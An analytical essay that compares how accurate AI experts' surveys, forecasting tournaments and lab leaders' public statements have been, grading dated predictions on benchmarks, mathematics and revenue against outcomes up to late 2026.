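In 2015 AI Impacts advised trusting surveys more than public statements, because it thought the biases toward publishing early dates should mostly be weaker in surveys. It added that there might be "other considerations".

This argument is about how well speakers represent their field, so it can help us decide which dates to believe only if the field as a whole is roughly right. In the invented field of 1,000 researchers, the survey median was 2050 and the speakers' median was 2035. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, the speakers will be off by three years and the survey by 18. The speakers were a badly skewed sample, but their bias toward early dates would have offset most of the field's error.

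When public statements give earlier dates than surveys, the statements are closer to the truth if the survey median is late by more than half the gap. For example, if the gap is ten years and the survey median is six years late, the statements are four years early. In 2015, few forecasts had resolved that could show whether AI experts were that late. Dozens have now, though most concern narrower achievements than human-level AI.

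### Early dates fail first

Counting failed predictions is a misleading way to compare the two sources. Of the 95 timeline predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied in 2012, 15 had failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. The dates given in the other 80 had not yet passed. Every prediction that anyone could check was therefore wrong, but this would be true no matter how accurate the other 80 turn out to be.

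Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2034, and three people have predicted it (the dates are invented):

| Predicted year | Verdict in 2026 | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Failed | 9 years early |
| 2035 | Still open | 1 year late |
| 2070 | Still open | 36 years late |

In 2026, only the first person's prediction has failed. The third person's will not count as a failure until 2034, even though its error is four times as large. Since surveys have usually given later dates than public statements, counting failures will favor surveys until human-level AI arrives.

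Armstrong and Sotala also found an "uncanny similarity" between the waiting times in the failed predictions and those in the rest. They thought recent predictions might therefore suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012. In Michie's 1972 poll, for example, 46 of the 63 respondents chose 50 years or more, so none of their answers could have failed by then. A 20-year forecast from 1965 is also weak evidence about a 20-year forecast from 2010, which does not expire until 2030.

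A fairer test uses events with a fixed deadline and penalizes predictions that are too late as much as those that are too early. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and so does someone who gives 10% to an event that does.

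### Forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the largest set of older forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

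Four of these were about AI benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
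| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at about 1 in 43, and domain experts at about 1 in 12. The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so the results are not independent. A forecaster who misjudged those improvements would have missed every question.

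The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the domain experts expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

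The Olympiad is a rare case in which people had also made public statements about the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had a public bet on it, with Yudkowsky putting the chance of gold by 2025 at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%. Yudkowsky's figure was the closest of the four, but he had not said that gold was more likely than not.

### Forecasts from 2025

In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, by contrast, the median answers about benchmarks were mostly close. Epoch AI counts 421 entrants, who had to predict the best scores at the end of that year:

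| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of the forecasts were either too low by more than a rounding error or several points too high, but only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some entrants had assumed companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since a model that can win a hacking contest might attract unwelcome scrutiny. The entrants had an advantage over the 2022 forecasters because they were forecasting only a year ahead.

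LEAP's experts, a broader group than these mostly bullish entrants, did worse on a similar question. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of that forecast.

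The jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out that the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them. A forecaster who knew this might have guessed that one model would soon solve several. The benchmark's problems also change over time, which may be why Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a higher result of 53% for the end of 2025.

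Forecasts of FrontierMath scores can be compared more directly. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. Months earlier, the median entrant in the AI forecasting survey had correctly forecast 40% by the end of 2025. So the forecasts depended heavily on who was asked, even when nobody was seeking publicity.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

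The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. Murphy and colleagues reported a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. LEAP's median expert also gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

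Events moved much faster than the median survey forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

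Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Instead of a conventional paper, he published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it.

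LEAP's forecasts will nevertheless take years to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even a paper published in September 2026 could not meet these conditions before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no", even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by the end of 2026.

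Mayland noticed the rule and gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will score very well, although it didn't reflect any doubt about AI's ability. Other panelists gave low numbers because they thought current AI lacked the necessary creativity. The median combines both kinds of answer, so we can't tell how much of the experts' caution came from misjudging AI and how much came from reading the rules.

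Todd reports that in the 2024 ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis in about 2054, which was 28 years too late. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the median forecast for a proof on the forecasting website Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

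A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI to work independently and the result to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof found jointly with Alpöge would not count, and the median forecast could still prove correct.

Public statements about these problems were both more and less accurate than the survey answers. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His range ended around July 2026 and a different company released a solution two months later, so he was very close on the timing but wrong about who would solve it.

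In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of the problems. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released its solution. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". A collection of only predictions of success would include Hassabis's near miss but omit both skeptics' errors.

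Hassabis's remark also influenced the survey. Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited it, and Mayland said it was the biggest factor in his forecast because he had to decide whether the head of DeepMind was "a serious person". LEAP's answers are therefore not fully independent of lab leaders' statements, and the difference between the two sources depends partly on how much respondents believe the leaders.

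In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some dates are hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", which is progress through sustained effort and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved because they know how unpredictable insight is. If human-level AI also depends on new ideas, errors of a decade or more should be common in both public statements and survey answers.

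### Lab leaders' hits and misses

Several of the leaders' other claims have now reached their deadlines:

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Disputable, probably missed |
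| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and mathematicians are close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem | About July 2026 | OpenAI released a solution in September 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |

Musk's claim is the clearest failure. At the end of 2025, the best AI systems still failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, which include adding page numbers to a document. Although "increasingly likely" can describe a chance that is growing but still small, most readers would have taken it to mean that the event would probably happen.

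Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant. He was wrong about the software industry as a whole but much closer about Anthropic, which reported 80% in 2026. If "we will be there" meant 90% confidence, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The domain experts' 8.6% forecast for Olympiad gold scores 0.84, so the two errors were about equally bad, though in opposite directions.

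Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. If he meant a 40% chance and it didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.16, which is fairly good (0 is perfect and 1 is worst). Companies started using agents that year, but whether the agents materially changed output depends on the company and the measure.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, is harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it tracked, and counted four misses and one hit. Three of the misses were by Musk, Amodei and Altman. The hit was Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad, which the site counted even though he had given the event a probability of only "at least 16%". It also counted Altman's prediction as a miss, although he had said only "may".

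The site's 20% success rate also depends on which dates have already passed. Hassabis's prediction of AGI in five to ten years and Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away are both still open, and neither can fail for years. The site sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, so the rate applies to unusually bold claims, not to public statements in general.

*AI 2027* allows a more systematic check because it contains many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though a different way of averaging the results gave 75% to 84%. At 65%, developments the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months. With more data, their preliminary estimate in July 2026 was 75%, or about 16 months. They were grading their own work,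 but all these figures imply that the scenario was too early by months rather than decades.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group he judged to have been mostly too optimistic, and their error was small.

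He went through individual forecasts and checked each against the latest figures. Much of his evidence comes from LEAP:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
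| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd forecast a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which he thought was on track. He did much worse on mathematics, where he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

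Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model at 10% should next reach 20%, not 12%.

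His rule is that whatever company leaders expect within six months will take six to 18. The other evidence fits this fairly well. What Hassabis expected in 12 to 18 months took about 20, and the pace of *AI 2027* is also within the range. Amodei's claim about code fits only if he was talking about companies like his own.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a stake in showing that people had underestimated AI. He did, however, report his own large errors. Many of the measures rise together whenever a better model appears, so five underestimates are weaker evidence than they seem. Progress was also unusually fast during the period, which makes anyone who habitually gives early dates look good, whereas eighteen months of stagnation would have reversed the ranking.

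Superforecasters and company leaders weren't answering the same questions. The superforecasters had to give numbers for measures someone else had chosen, while the leaders chose their own claims and often left them vague. A leader who makes ten predictions in interviews may become known for the two that came true or the two that failed most embarrassingly. A fair ranking would have to include every dated claim the leaders made over the same period.

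Applying the rule to longer predictions is also risky. The rule comes mostly from predictions of two years or less about tasks that AI companies were already working on, and there is no similar record for decade-long forecasts. In January 2025 Altman thought AGI would probably exist within four years. Multiplying those four years by one to three gives a date between 2029 and 2037, still well before the LEAP experts' 2050.

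### Jobs, revenue and public opinion

Forecasters who expected fast technical progress were not always right about its social effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Anyone who had inferred mass unemployment from the benchmark scores would have been wrong. It is too early to judge Amodei's May 2025 warning about unemployment.

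In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. His advice was bad, but job growth alone doesn't prove that he was wrong about the technology, since he was predicting its performance rather than employment.

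Revenue exceeded forecasts, even those of people who expected rapid progress. Entrants in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of that year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The survey entrants overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

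*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Nardo attributes the technical successes largely to extending trends on graphs, a method that works poorly for politics. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's date for when AI will replace all jobs, which also depends on laws, employers and customers.

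### Human-level AI

Even accurate benchmark forecasts may be weak evidence of who is right about human-level AI. In the 2025 survey, entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, which could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about dates. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree mainly about how much can be learned from benchmark scores about progress toward HLMI.

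In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on humanity's long-term risks, so knowing who had forecast best did not help the organizers decide whose long-term views to believe.

The midpoint between Altman's date of January 2029 and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 is around the end of 2039. If AGI arrives before then, Altman will have been closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey implies that the median expert saw about a 20% chance of this. Experts have often underestimated AI's abilities since 2022, so that figure is probably too low, but nobody knows how to convert their errors about mathematics and programming benchmarks into a correction in years.

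A more direct test will be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, which was a question in the 2022 tournament. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If Altman is right about 2029, both groups will have made another large error in the same direction.
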